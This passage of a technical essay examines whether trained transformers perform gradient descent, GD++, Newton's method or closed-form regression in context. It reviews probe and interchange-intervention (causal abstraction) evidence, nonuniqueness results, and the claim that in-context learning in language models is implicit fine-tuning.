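One attention head can do both at once. In a direction where $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue $s$, the transformation multiplies the inputs by $1-\gamma s$, so the eigenvalue becomes $s(1-\gamma s)^2$. Large eigenvalues shrink a lot and small ones barely change. In the earlier hard problem, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, setting $\gamma$ to 0.9 changes them to 0.01 and 0.0098. The condition number falls from 100 to about 1.02, so one more gradient step of the right size nearly solves the problem.

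A one-layer network can't benefit from transforming the inputs, since no later layer uses the result. That explains why plain gradient descent is enough to match one layer, while GD++ matches deeper networks.

GD++ became the candidate only after plain gradient descent had failed. Researchers who keep modifying a candidate will eventually find one that fits, so the fit alone is little evidence about the network. But a candidate found this way can still fail on data that wasn't used to tune it. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ and the step size to make GD++ predict the labels well, not to make it agree with the network. They then rescaled the inputs and the weight vectors, and also drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions instead of the uniform one used in training. The two-layer network that applies the same layer twice had almost exactly the same loss as GD++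 in all these tests.

For this network, there is also evidence in the weights. Averaging its weights with those of the GD++ construction didn't raise the loss. The group also read $\gamma$ directly from the trained weights:

| Examples per prompt | $\gamma$ in the trained weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 |
| 25 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.029 |

If $\gamma$ serves to even out the eigenvalues, it should fall as prompts get longer, because $X^\top X$ is a sum over the examples and its eigenvalues grow with the number of examples. It does fall, and its values are only slightly smaller than the best ones the group calculated from the range of eigenvalues. An arbitrary fitting parameter would not be expected to follow this pattern, so the result is stronger evidence against the objection than the match in predictions is.

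The case is weaker for the five-layer network, whose layers all have different weights. It matched GD++ less well on inputs far from the training scale. Averaging the weights usually raised the loss, perhaps because scalings in different layers affect each other and the simple correction doesn't remove them. For networks with more than two layers, the experimenters also clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in both the network and the candidate. Clipping makes both losses level off at large scales, so agreement there is weaker evidence.

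### When does a modified method stop being gradient descent?

GD++ uses the curvature of the loss, $X^\top X$, as well as the gradient. Whether it still counts as gradient descent depends on how broadly the term is defined, and a broad enough definition makes the claim that a transformer runs gradient descent empty. If "gradient descent" includes preconditioning by any matrix $A$ computed from the prompt, one step from zero can give $A\,X^\top y$ for any such $A$. Setting $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}$ gives OLS, and setting $A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$ gives ridge regression. Under this definition, a network that inverted the matrix directly would also count as running one step of gradient descent.

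Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2009) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no suitable definition of sameness exists for algorithms. A strict definition would treat an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, so that any two programs either run the same algorithm or don't.

One difficulty with such a definition is that sameness has to be transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. We can modify plain gradient descent by allowing a different size for each step, and then a different step size for each direction, which is a fixed preconditioner. We can then let the preconditioner depend on the prompt, a little at first and finally so much that it equals $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Many people would accept each change as a variant of the previous method, but the last method is OLS.

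A claim that a network runs gradient descent therefore needs to specify the exact update rule and which quantities may depend on the prompt. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size progresses slowly when the condition number is high. GD++ with a fixed $\gamma$ progresses quickly, but only while the eigenvalues stay in the range that suits $\gamma$. With 25 examples per prompt, von Oswald and colleagues found that the condition numbers rose sharply once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1, just above the trained value of 0.099. Experimenters can test both of these predictions, but neither follows from the broader claim that the network runs some form of gradient descent.

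### How much progress each layer makes

Nobody has matched the weights of full transformers with softmax attention and many layers to a formula. Fu and colleagues instead measured how the prediction develops from layer to layer. They froze the network and trained a linear read-out for each layer. Then they used the similarity scores described earlier to look for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose predictions best matched those of each layer.

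The predictions improved from layer to layer. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved them about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer's predictions grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers added little, since the predictions were already close to OLS. Progress accelerated in the same way in a 24-layer network.

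The linear trend for Newton's method and the exponential trend for gradient descent reflect the same finding, because the number of gradient steps needed to match Newton's method grows exponentially with the number of Newton iterations. How many steps are needed depends on Newton's starting guess, which here is a multiple of $H$. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, $k$ Newton iterations recover a fraction of roughly $2^k s^2$ of the coefficient in a direction with a small eigenvalue $s$, while $m$ gradient steps recover roughly $ms$. The two methods therefore begin to fit the same directions when $m$ is about $2^{k/2}$. By this estimate, the 21 iterations that match the final layers are equivalent to about 1,450 gradient steps, and at three iterations per layer, the equivalent number of gradient steps grows by a factor of about 2.8 with each layer.

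This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, which would allow only 12 steps. It is also evidence against layers with different step sizes, because in the directions with small eigenvalues, the best 12 step sizes achieve only about as much as $12^2 = 144$ equal steps.

The test on ill-conditioned inputs also suggests that the transformer behaves more like Newton's method than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues chose a new set of ten high-variance directions for each prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer's last layers matched about 21 Newton iterations, as they did on ordinary inputs. A fixed preconditioner wouldn't help gradient descent here, because the directions that need correcting change from prompt to prompt.

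The layers need not correspond one-to-one to an algorithm's steps, because some may do other work. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on prompts like these, with inputs and labels in separate tokens, it matched one gradient step, not two. Just before the loss dropped during training, the first layer's output at each input became sensitive to the next token, so this layer apparently copied each label into its input's token. Similar preparation might explain why the first two layers of Fu and colleagues' network make almost no progress.

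### A shared rate doesn't single out Newton's method

Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers. Three of the extra layers set up the starting guess, and the other five turn the result into a prediction. The hidden size only has to grow in proportion to the dimension $d$, because the token of example $i$ stores the vector $Mx_i$ rather than the whole $d$-by-$d$ matrix $M$. Consistent with this, trained 12-layer networks with hidden sizes of 32 and 64 came close to OLS on 20-dimensional problems, but those with smaller hidden sizes did not.

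However, the trained network can't be following this construction. With 12 layers, the construction has room for only four Newton iterations, but the network's predictions match those of 21. The proof shows that a transformer can reach a rate like Newton's, but it doesn't explain how the trained network does so.

GD++, which came from the group that argued for gradient descent, is one possibility. Suppose each layer has its own $\gamma$, chosen in advance for the largest and smallest eigenvalues that can occur. If those eigenvalues start at 1 and 0.01, the condition number is at most 17, 3.6, 1.3 and 1.02 after layers one to four, respectively. The first layer alone cuts the number of gradient steps needed by a factor of about six, more than the factor of 2.8 estimated above for the transformer's middle layers. Progress also speeds up near the end, as it does with Newton's method. None of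 this depends on the directions of the eigenvectors, so it holds even if those directions change with every prompt.

The gradient descent variant mentioned earlier, which converges as fast as Newton's method, comes from *Linear Transformers Are Versatile In-Context Learners* by Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024). Fu and colleagues describe the variant as implicitly approximating the matrix inverse, and cite it to support their claim that transformers use second-order methods. Someone who thinks that transformers run gradient descent could cite it just as well. The two sides agree about the convergence rate, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call the method.

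The layerwise results exclude some candidates. Besides plain gradient descent, Fu and colleagues tested conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS. Neither uses full second-order information, and both converged more slowly than the transformer did across its layers.

The new read-outs show only which predictions an observer can extract from a layer with a linear formula. The next layer might not use those predictions, just as the machine in the first section didn't use the list on its screen. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the layer's state and check whether later layers respond as they would under the candidate algorithm.

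### Networks that divide

Stacking linear attention layers doesn't let a network compute the OLS formula exactly either, because its output is still a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt and OLS requires division. Methods such as gradient descent and GD++, which approximate division by repeated multiplication, are the natural candidates for such a network. Most transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues used it for division in their ridge regression construction.

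*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* applies the same idea to regression with one input variable $u$. The least squares prediction is then

$$\hat y(u) = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the examples' inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is their covariance with the labels. The construction has two layers, two heads and only four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second puts four numbers into each token: $V$, a tiny multiple of $C(u-\bar x)$, the negative of that multiple, and $-V$.

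The standard deviation of those four numbers is almost exactly $V/\sqrt 2$ because the middle two are so small. Normalization therefore divides each number by $V$, up to a constant factor. If $V = 2$, $C(u - \bar x) = 6$ and the tiny multiple is 0.001, the token is (2, 0.006, −0.006, −2). Its standard deviation is about 1.414, so the second entry becomes 0.00424. Multiplying by the constant $1000/\sqrt 2$ gives 3, which is 6 divided by 2.

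To see whether training finds this method, the study trained ten networks of this size on prompts with 50 examples. It then measured whether one over the standard deviation in the second layer's normalization rose and fell with $1/V$ across 1,000 new prompts. In the construction, the correlation would be nearly 1. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, repeated the experiment with a mask that keeps the query out of the averages, which made the construction more accurate. In each experiment, the correlation was above 0.9 in two of ten runs. These are some of the more accurate runs:

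| Experiment | Average test error | Correlation with $1/V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without mask | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| Without mask | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| Without mask | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| With mask | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| With mask | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| With mask | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| With mask | 0.000109 | 0.99 |

Networks with the same architecture and training procedure, and with similar accuracy, thus seem to compute the answer in different ways. Without the mask, the most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51. A claim that "transformers" use any one algorithm on this task would be wrong for some of these networks.

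Hagiwara examined the most accurate masked network. In the construction, the query's token ends up with the whole answer. In the trained network, the query's token supplied the slope of the line, but the tokens of the 50 examples supplied part of the constant. Both contributions also contained terms absent from the least squares formula, such as 0.72 times $\bar y/V$ in one and −0.72 times $\bar y/V$ in the other, which canceled in the sum. Hagiwara says these differences arise because many sets of weights give the same output, and concludes that the network uses the closed-form solution in this sense.

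Test error alone does not distinguish the network from gradient descent. Four gradient steps with the best step size tried had a test error of 0.000061, and the network had 0.000058. Four steps are enough because the variance of 50 standard Gaussian inputs is usually close to 1, which makes the problem easy. The argument against gradient descent is based on the normalization and on the network's size, since Hagiwara's construction for two gradient steps already needs three layers. Hagiwara suggests that the small size may push the network toward the closed form, and that larger networks might use gradient descent.

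The training conditions also favored a closed-form solution. The target was the least squares prediction rather than a noisy label, and a penalty on the size of some weights encouraged compact solutions. Most importantly, with one input variable, inverting the matrix takes a single division. With 20 variables, layer normalization can still divide by only one number at a time. The formula that Akyürek and colleagues used avoids this problem by updating the inverse once for each example, but 40 examples require 40 updates, which is too many for a 12-layer network unless each layer performs several.

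## Changing internal states to test for a particular algorithm

To test for mechanistic equivalence, an experimenter first has to find where a network might store the candidate algorithm's variables, and then change them.

### Probes show what a layer contains

Akyürek and colleagues looked for the intermediate quantities of the textbook methods in transformers trained on four-dimensional problems. They froze each trained network and trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to compute a target from the vectors in one layer. The targets were the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the OLS weight vector. The probes recovered the moment vector from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12, the order in which a program would compute them. After a given number of examples, the probes relied mainly on the token of the latest label, or on several later labels once there were more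 than four examples.

Several candidate algorithms would produce this result. They all use $X^\top y$, and gradient descent and Newton's method also converge to the OLS weights if they run long enough.

A probe can also recover a quantity that the network never uses. Suppose an attention head adds up the products $y_i x_i$ and writes the total into spare entries of the query's vector, which no later layer reads. A probe would recover $X^\top y$ perfectly, yet deleting the head would leave every prediction unchanged. Such a head could survive training because it doesn't affect the loss. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, a small network built so that a probe finds information with no causal role.

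Akyürek and colleagues ran two checks on their probes, but neither tests whether the model uses the information the probes recover. In the first, they applied the probes to the input layer. The probes did badly there, so they weren't doing the whole computation themselves. However, each probe averages the token vectors with fixed weights before applying its nonlinear part. At the input layer, this averaging mixes the examples together, so the probe can't match inputs to labels. For the moment vector, a layer that multiplied each input by its label would fix this.

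The second check used a control network trained on tasks that all had the same weight vector, with every entry equal to 1. Probes recovered the moments much less accurately from this network. But this network can predict each label by adding up the entries of the query, without using the examples. The comparison shows that a network that learns from its examples keeps more information about them, which any algorithm for learning from them requires.

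Another of their results concerns whether the network uses a weight vector. If its last step were a dot product between a stored weight vector and the query, its predictions would be exactly linear in the query. On eight-dimensional problems with fewer examples than dimensions, the predictions were not fully linear and only gradually became so. With few examples, then, the network either doesn't simply estimate a weight vector and apply it, or does so only approximately.

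### Swapping states between inputs

In the method Geiger and colleagues propose, the experimenter writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, looks for places in the network that might hold the algorithm's variables, and tests each place with an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this intervention as running the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its internal variables to the values they would have had on another input, the source.

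Their example is a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the vector at $L$, then substitutes that vector at $L$ while running the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The answer stays at 6 if the network doesn't use the vector at $L$, and becomes 15 if $L$ already holds the sum of all three digits. A probe might find $x + y$ at $L$ in all three cases.

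If the answer matches the hypothesis for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Each variable in the algorithm then corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. Three digits give a million pairs to test. For larger problems, researchers sample pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. It also covers variables spread over many neurons, for which the experimenter translates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and translates back.

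Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT classified 88% of the test pairs correctly, while an LSTM classified 46% correctly. By swapping internal states, they found that the BERT-based network partly followed the tree-shaped procedure that generated the correct answers, but they found no such structure in the LSTM.

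### A swap test for regression

The same method would test for gradient descent as follows:

1. For each candidate algorithm, list the variables that it carries from one step to the next.
2. Find the places where the network might store them.
3. Copy the stored values from one prompt's run into another's.
4. Compute what each candidate would output after the same replacement, and compare that with the network's output.

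Regression outputs are real numbers, so the experimenter would measure how far the network's output is from each candidate algorithm's prediction instead of counting exact matches. The test is most informative for pairs of prompts on which the candidates' predictions are far apart.

In the following hypothetical case, the input has one dimension, each prompt contains two examples, and the query is 1, so the prediction equals the estimated weight.

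- Prompt A has inputs 1 and 0 with labels 2 and 0. The average squared input, which is the curvature of the loss, is 0.5, and the solution is 2.
- Prompt B has inputs 1 and 1 with labels 6 and 6. The curvature is 1 and the solution is 6.

On prompt A, 16 gradient steps of size 1 give 1.99997. Four Newton iterations that start from an inverse estimate of 1 give exactly the same number, as the earlier equivalence requires, and OLS gives 2. The three procedures also agree on prompt B, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary predictions.

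With two steps remaining, the experimenter replaces the network's state on prompt A with its state from prompt B. If the network runs gradient descent, that state is the weight estimate, which is 6 on prompt B. The next step moves the estimate from 6 to $6 - 0.5\,(6-2) = 4$, and the last step moves it to 3. A closed-form method that has already finished no longer uses the examples, so the inserted 6 doesn't change.

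Newton's method keeps an estimate $M$ of the inverse curvature, which is 1 on prompt B and 2 on prompt A. If we insert 1 as the estimate on prompt A, the next two estimates are $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and $3 - 0.5 \times 2.25 = 1.875$. The method then multiplies the second estimate by prompt A's average of $y_i x_i$, which is 1, so the prediction is also 1.875.

| What the network runs on prompt A | Value inserted from prompt B | Prediction after the swap |
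|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, two steps left | Weight estimate 6 | 3 |
| Closed-form method, already finished | Weight estimate 6 | 6 |
| Newton's method, two iterations left | Inverse estimate 1 | 1.875 |
| Any method that ignores the stored weight estimate | Weight estimate 6 | about 2 |

The last row covers a network running Newton's method in which a probe happens to find a weight estimate. The next iteration doesn't use that estimate, so replacing it changes nothing.

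A single swap is weak evidence, because a network could arrive at 3 for some other reason. But the candidates also predict how the output changes with the inserted value. With curvature $s$, solution $w^*$ and $r$ steps left, gradient descent turns an inserted weight $w$ into

$$w^* + (1-\eta s)^r\,(w - w^*)$$

while Newton's method turns an inserted inverse estimate $m$ into a weight of

$$w^*\big(1-(1-ms)^{2^r}\big)$$

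Under gradient descent, the output changes in proportion to the change in the inserted weight. On prompt A, inserting a weight of 1 gives 1.75 and inserting 3 gives 2.25, so the errors are equal in size and opposite in sign. Newton's method squares the error at each iteration, which removes its sign, so inverse estimates of 1 and 3 both give 1.875. An inverse estimate of 5 gives −8.125, because the iteration diverges when the estimate is more than twice the true inverse.

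The experimenter can also vary the curvature of prompt A. Two gradient steps of size 1 leave 64% of a disturbance when the curvature is 0.2, 25% when it is 0.5, and 4% when it is 0.8. If a network matched this relationship between curvature and remaining disturbance at several layers, with the right number of remaining steps for each layer, the result would be hard to explain without something like gradient descent in its later layers.

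### Weights or remaining errors

The example assumes that the network stores a weight estimate, but the construction by von Oswald and colleagues stores the remaining errors $y_i - wx_i$ in the label slots and the negative of the current prediction in the query's slot. An experimenter who looked only for a stored weight would find nothing to swap and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't run gradient descent.

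Copying the remaining errors naively would be even more misleading. With two steps left, the errors on prompt B are zero, and the query's slot holds −6. If the experimenter copies all these values into prompt A, the later layers have no error to correct and the prediction stays at 6. A closed-form method would be expected to respond the same way, even though this network runs gradient descent.

To insert a weight of 6 correctly, the experimenter must work out what the slots would contain on prompt A if the weight were 6. The first error would be 2 − 6 = −4, the second would be 0, and the query's slot would hold −6. The next layer changes the first error to −2 and the query's slot to −4, and the last layer changes them to −1 and −3. The prediction is then 3, as it should be.

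The state of GD++ includes the transformed inputs, so a swap has to replace those too. In the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues, replacing the inverse estimate means rewriting the vector $Mx_i$ in every token. A testable hypothesis therefore has to specify both the algorithm, such as gradient descent or Newton's method, and how the transformer stores its variables. A failed swap is evidence only against that combination of algorithm and storage method.

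### Several algorithms can pass

A network that passes all the swaps for one candidate algorithm might also pass them for another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could try every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

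They searched in two directions. First, they took every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran it on its own. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit.

In the other direction, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

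As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

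These numbers overstate how hard it is to tell which algorithm a network runs, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. In another XOR network, they tested all 56 formulas up to a certain depth. The swaps ruled out 52 but didn't distinguish among the four that had valid placements.

Some of the labelings also differ only in situations that never occur. In one circuit, two first-layer neurons can act as NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only when both are 0. The activations are then consistent with a second-layer neuron that computes the OR of these two or one that copies the NAND neuron. These interpretations differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination. An experimenter could force the combination by copying one neuron's value from another input,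 and then check the second-layer neuron's value to decide between the two interpretations.

Swaps are also an unusually weak test on XOR. It has four inputs, so each variable allows only 16 pairs of base and source, and the output is always 0 or 1. A regression network has to produce the right real number for every pair of prompts, so a wrong candidate algorithm has many more chances to fail. Fewer algorithms should therefore pass the test, but nobody has shown that only one does.

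### Mappings that do the work themselves

The mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can also make the test too easy to pass. The standard method for distributed variables searches for a rotation of the activations, which is a linear mapping, that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible mapping is allowed, essentially any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that gives the same outputs.

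The proof assumes that every layer keeps all the information in the input, that every possible output can be produced by some state of each layer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, which holds for text and digital images. The proof covers networks that choose among a set of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to regression, but the same idea should work there.

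Suppose we test for gradient descent in a transformer that has already finished computing a closed-form solution on prompt A. The translated state contains everything about prompt A, plus the weight of 6 inserted from prompt B. A flexible enough mapping back to activations can calculate that gradient descent would now give 3 and produce activations that make the transformer output 3. The transformer would pass the test because the mapping runs gradient descent.

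Behavioral equivalence is one of the theorem's assumptions. Once a candidate algorithm matches the network's outputs, showing that it also passes the swap test under some unrestricted mapping adds no evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings and found that they work even on networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences like one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the other person. With nonlinear mappings, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step.

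On a second task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors are either both equal or both unequal, the most flexible mapping reached more than 80% on an untrained network. But one candidate algorithm, which first copies one of the vectors, stayed at about 50% with all the mappings, apparently because even the most flexible one wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a computer will find it from a limited number of examples.

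### Replies to the uniqueness problem

One reply is to restrict the mappings, for example to linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings scored close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose with the model's accuracy. Success with a linear mapping is therefore evidence about the network.

For in-context regression, requiring a linear mapping might exclude the right answer. Akyürek and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer recovered both $X^\top y$ and the weights better than linear probes did, so their networks appear to store these quantities nonlinearly. A linear mapping could therefore miss a variable that the network uses, but a nonlinear mapping could pass the test with a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's flexibility against its accuracy, a problem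 that researchers also debated for probes and never settled.

Regression offers some protection because the candidate algorithms come with formulas, so an experimenter can fix the mapping in advance, for example by assuming that the label slots hold $y_i - wx_i$. If the mapping has to be learned, the experimenter can fit it on prompts with one range of curvatures and test it on another. Sutter and colleagues scored their mappings on new inputs of the same kind as those used for fitting, so their high scores don't show that such mappings would pass this stricter test. Fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained transformer would show how much of the score comes from the mapping alone.

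A second reply is to demand several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to show that any component it leaves out has no relevant effect. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different algorithm for needing one more neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, also proposes judging such claims along five dimensions instead of by one score.

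A third reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether swaps give a false picture of how a network normally works. Critics argued that they do, because swaps can activate dormant pathways, parts of the network that play no role on ordinary inputs. Defenders answered in part that explanations found with swaps still let people predict and control what the network does.

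This third standard would be enough for some purposes in regression. If two descriptions predict the same output after every possible change to every layer, choosing between them depends on when two algorithms count as the same, and that question has no general answer. The standard is still demanding, since it would rule out a gradient descent explanation that worked on ordinary prompts but failed when someone changed the weight estimate at layer 6.

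The objection about dormant pathways also applies to the swap test for regression. A trained network would rarely combine a weight estimate of 6 with prompt A's examples on its own, and its later layers may handle that combination badly. Smaller changes to the estimate are less likely to cause this problem. If a network responds as gradient descent predicts to a weight of 2.1 but not to 6, it may run gradient descent only within the range of states that occurred in training.

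### Fuller evidence on another task

None of the regression studies discussed so far reports a swap test of this kind. Hill and colleagues did change an internal state by keeping only two directions of the final vectors, but that shows which directions the output depends on, not how the earlier layers computed them. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether deep transformers with softmax attention run gradient descent, Newton's method or something else.

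Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, have more complete evidence for a different task. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the number of different training chains affected whether the network memorized them or learned a general method.

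They compared the network's predictions with those of four candidate algorithms. Two memorize the training chains, infer which one produced the sequence, and use its probabilities. The other two are general and use only frequencies in the sequence itself. Each type has one version that counts single states and one that counts pairs of neighboring states. During training, the network's loss paused near the loss of one algorithm and then moved toward another's. With many training chains, it dropped abruptly to the level of the general algorithm that counts pairs.

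Gibson and colleagues then measured where each attention layer attends. When the network used the general pair-counting method, its first layer attended to the preceding state, and its second attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. If the current state is 3, for example, the second layer attends to whatever came after each earlier 3. When the network memorized using pairs, the first layer again attended to the preceding state, but the second averaged broadly over the sequence. Attention changed together with the network's predictions.

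They also replaced the vector sent from one component to another with its average over many sequences, one connection at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. This gave a sparse circuit for each of the four strategies. With minor alterations, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance. This is evidence that the circuits do most of the computation behind the predictions. Neither a probe nor a comparison of predictions could provide such evidence.

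Replacing a vector with its average shows that a connection matters, but swapping in a different vector is a more specific test of what information the connection carries. For example, an experimenter could replace the information about which state preceded a given position and check whether the estimated probabilities shift by the amount the changed count implies.

Gibson and colleagues also found that the type of circuit behind memorization can, with suitable dimensions, carry out the general pair-counting method, so two different mechanisms can give the same optimal predictions on this task. Their attention patterns help to tell them apart because one mechanism looks up particular earlier states and the other averages over the whole sequence. Attention patterns don't show this difference in regression, since gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method can all run on attention layers that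 combine every example.

Published constructions specify transformer weights that implement gradient descent and Newton's method. Researchers could first run the swap test on these transformers to check that it identifies each algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* uses interchange interventions during training to give a network a chosen causal structure. Researchers could use this method to train one transformer to follow gradient descent and another to follow Newton's method, with nearly the same predictions, and see whether someone who isn't told which is which can tell them apart with the swap test.

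## The same claim about pretrained language models

Experimenters trained the regression networks in the earlier sections to do regression in context. Language models are trained on ordinary text that isn't arranged into tasks with examples, yet they still learn tasks from their prompts. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient descent explains this ability too, and they describe in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task, by ordinary gradient descent on its weights.

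Dai and colleagues use the same words as von Oswald and colleagues but make a different claim. Von Oswald and colleagues claim that the transformer fits a small linear model to the pairs in its prompt, while Dai and colleagues claim that the examples change a language model's behavior as gradient steps on its own weights would. The gradient for the small model is a one-line formula, but the gradient for a language model involves all its layers and more than a billion weights. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call the second claim the strong correspondence and point out that the regression results don't support it.

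### Writing attention as a weight update

Suppose a linear layer starts with weights $W_0$ and takes gradient steps on inputs $x_i$. Each step adds the product $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights, where the error signal $e_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times minus the step size. For a new input $x$, the layer then gives

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

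The last sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and the new input as the query. This identity is exact and predates transformers.

Dai and colleagues apply it in reverse. They take one attention head and drop the softmax and a scaling factor. If $X$ holds the query's tokens and the $x'_i$ are the tokens of the examples, the head's output for a query vector $q$ is

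$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + \sum_i W_V x'_i\,(W_K x'_i)^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

They treat $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ as the initial weights, because it gives the head's output when the prompt has no examples (zero-shot learning). They treat $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ as a weight update and call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

This regrouping works for any key and value matrices, including random ones, so it can't be evidence that training produced a learning algorithm. In a real gradient step, $e_i$ has to be the derivative of a loss, but the values in an attention head needn't be related to an error at all.

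In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 6, a head that uses the labels as values adds 15 times the step size to a weight of zero, which is a gradient step. A head that uses the negated labels subtracts the same amount and makes its predictions worse. The regrouping turns both into a "weight update". The second head's update even reduces a loss, because for any values $v_i$ and keys $k_i$, a gradient step on the loss $-\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$ gives the head's update. But this loss is linear in $W$, so unless it is constant, it has no minimum and further steps never converge.

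By contrast, von Oswald and colleagues' claim about a single linear layer could have turned out false, because it depended on training producing particular matrices.

In a real transformer, the regrouping isn't exact. Softmax weights sum to one, so adding examples takes weight away from the query's own tokens. From the second layer on, those tokens also carry information from the examples, so the first term no longer equals what the head would compute without the examples. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way than their simplified version.

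### The comparison with fine-tuning

The case for the strong correspondence therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification tasks. Four tasks involve sentiment or subjectivity (SST2, SST5, MR and Subj), one asks for the topic of a news article (AGNews), and one asks whether a statement follows from a text (CB). They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, then separately fine-tuned it on the same examples and compared the two:

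| Score | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine between the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0, for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights on the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355, before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0, for random weights |

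Only the first score looks high, and it counts only the questions that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. It ignores questions that only in-context learning corrects. On SST2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while in-context learning raised it to 92.7%, so the two procedures must give different answers on at least 18% of the reviews. In-context learning made 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections on this task, slightly less than its accuracy on all the reviews. Across the six tasks, the smaller model's in-context accuracy averaged 75.5%, which makes the 85.6% in the table less impressive.

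The other scores are low for procedures that are supposed to be the same. If two changes have a cosine of 0.186, only 3.5% of the squared length of one lies along the other. A rank correlation of 0.193 means the two procedures order about 60% of the pairs of example tokens the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

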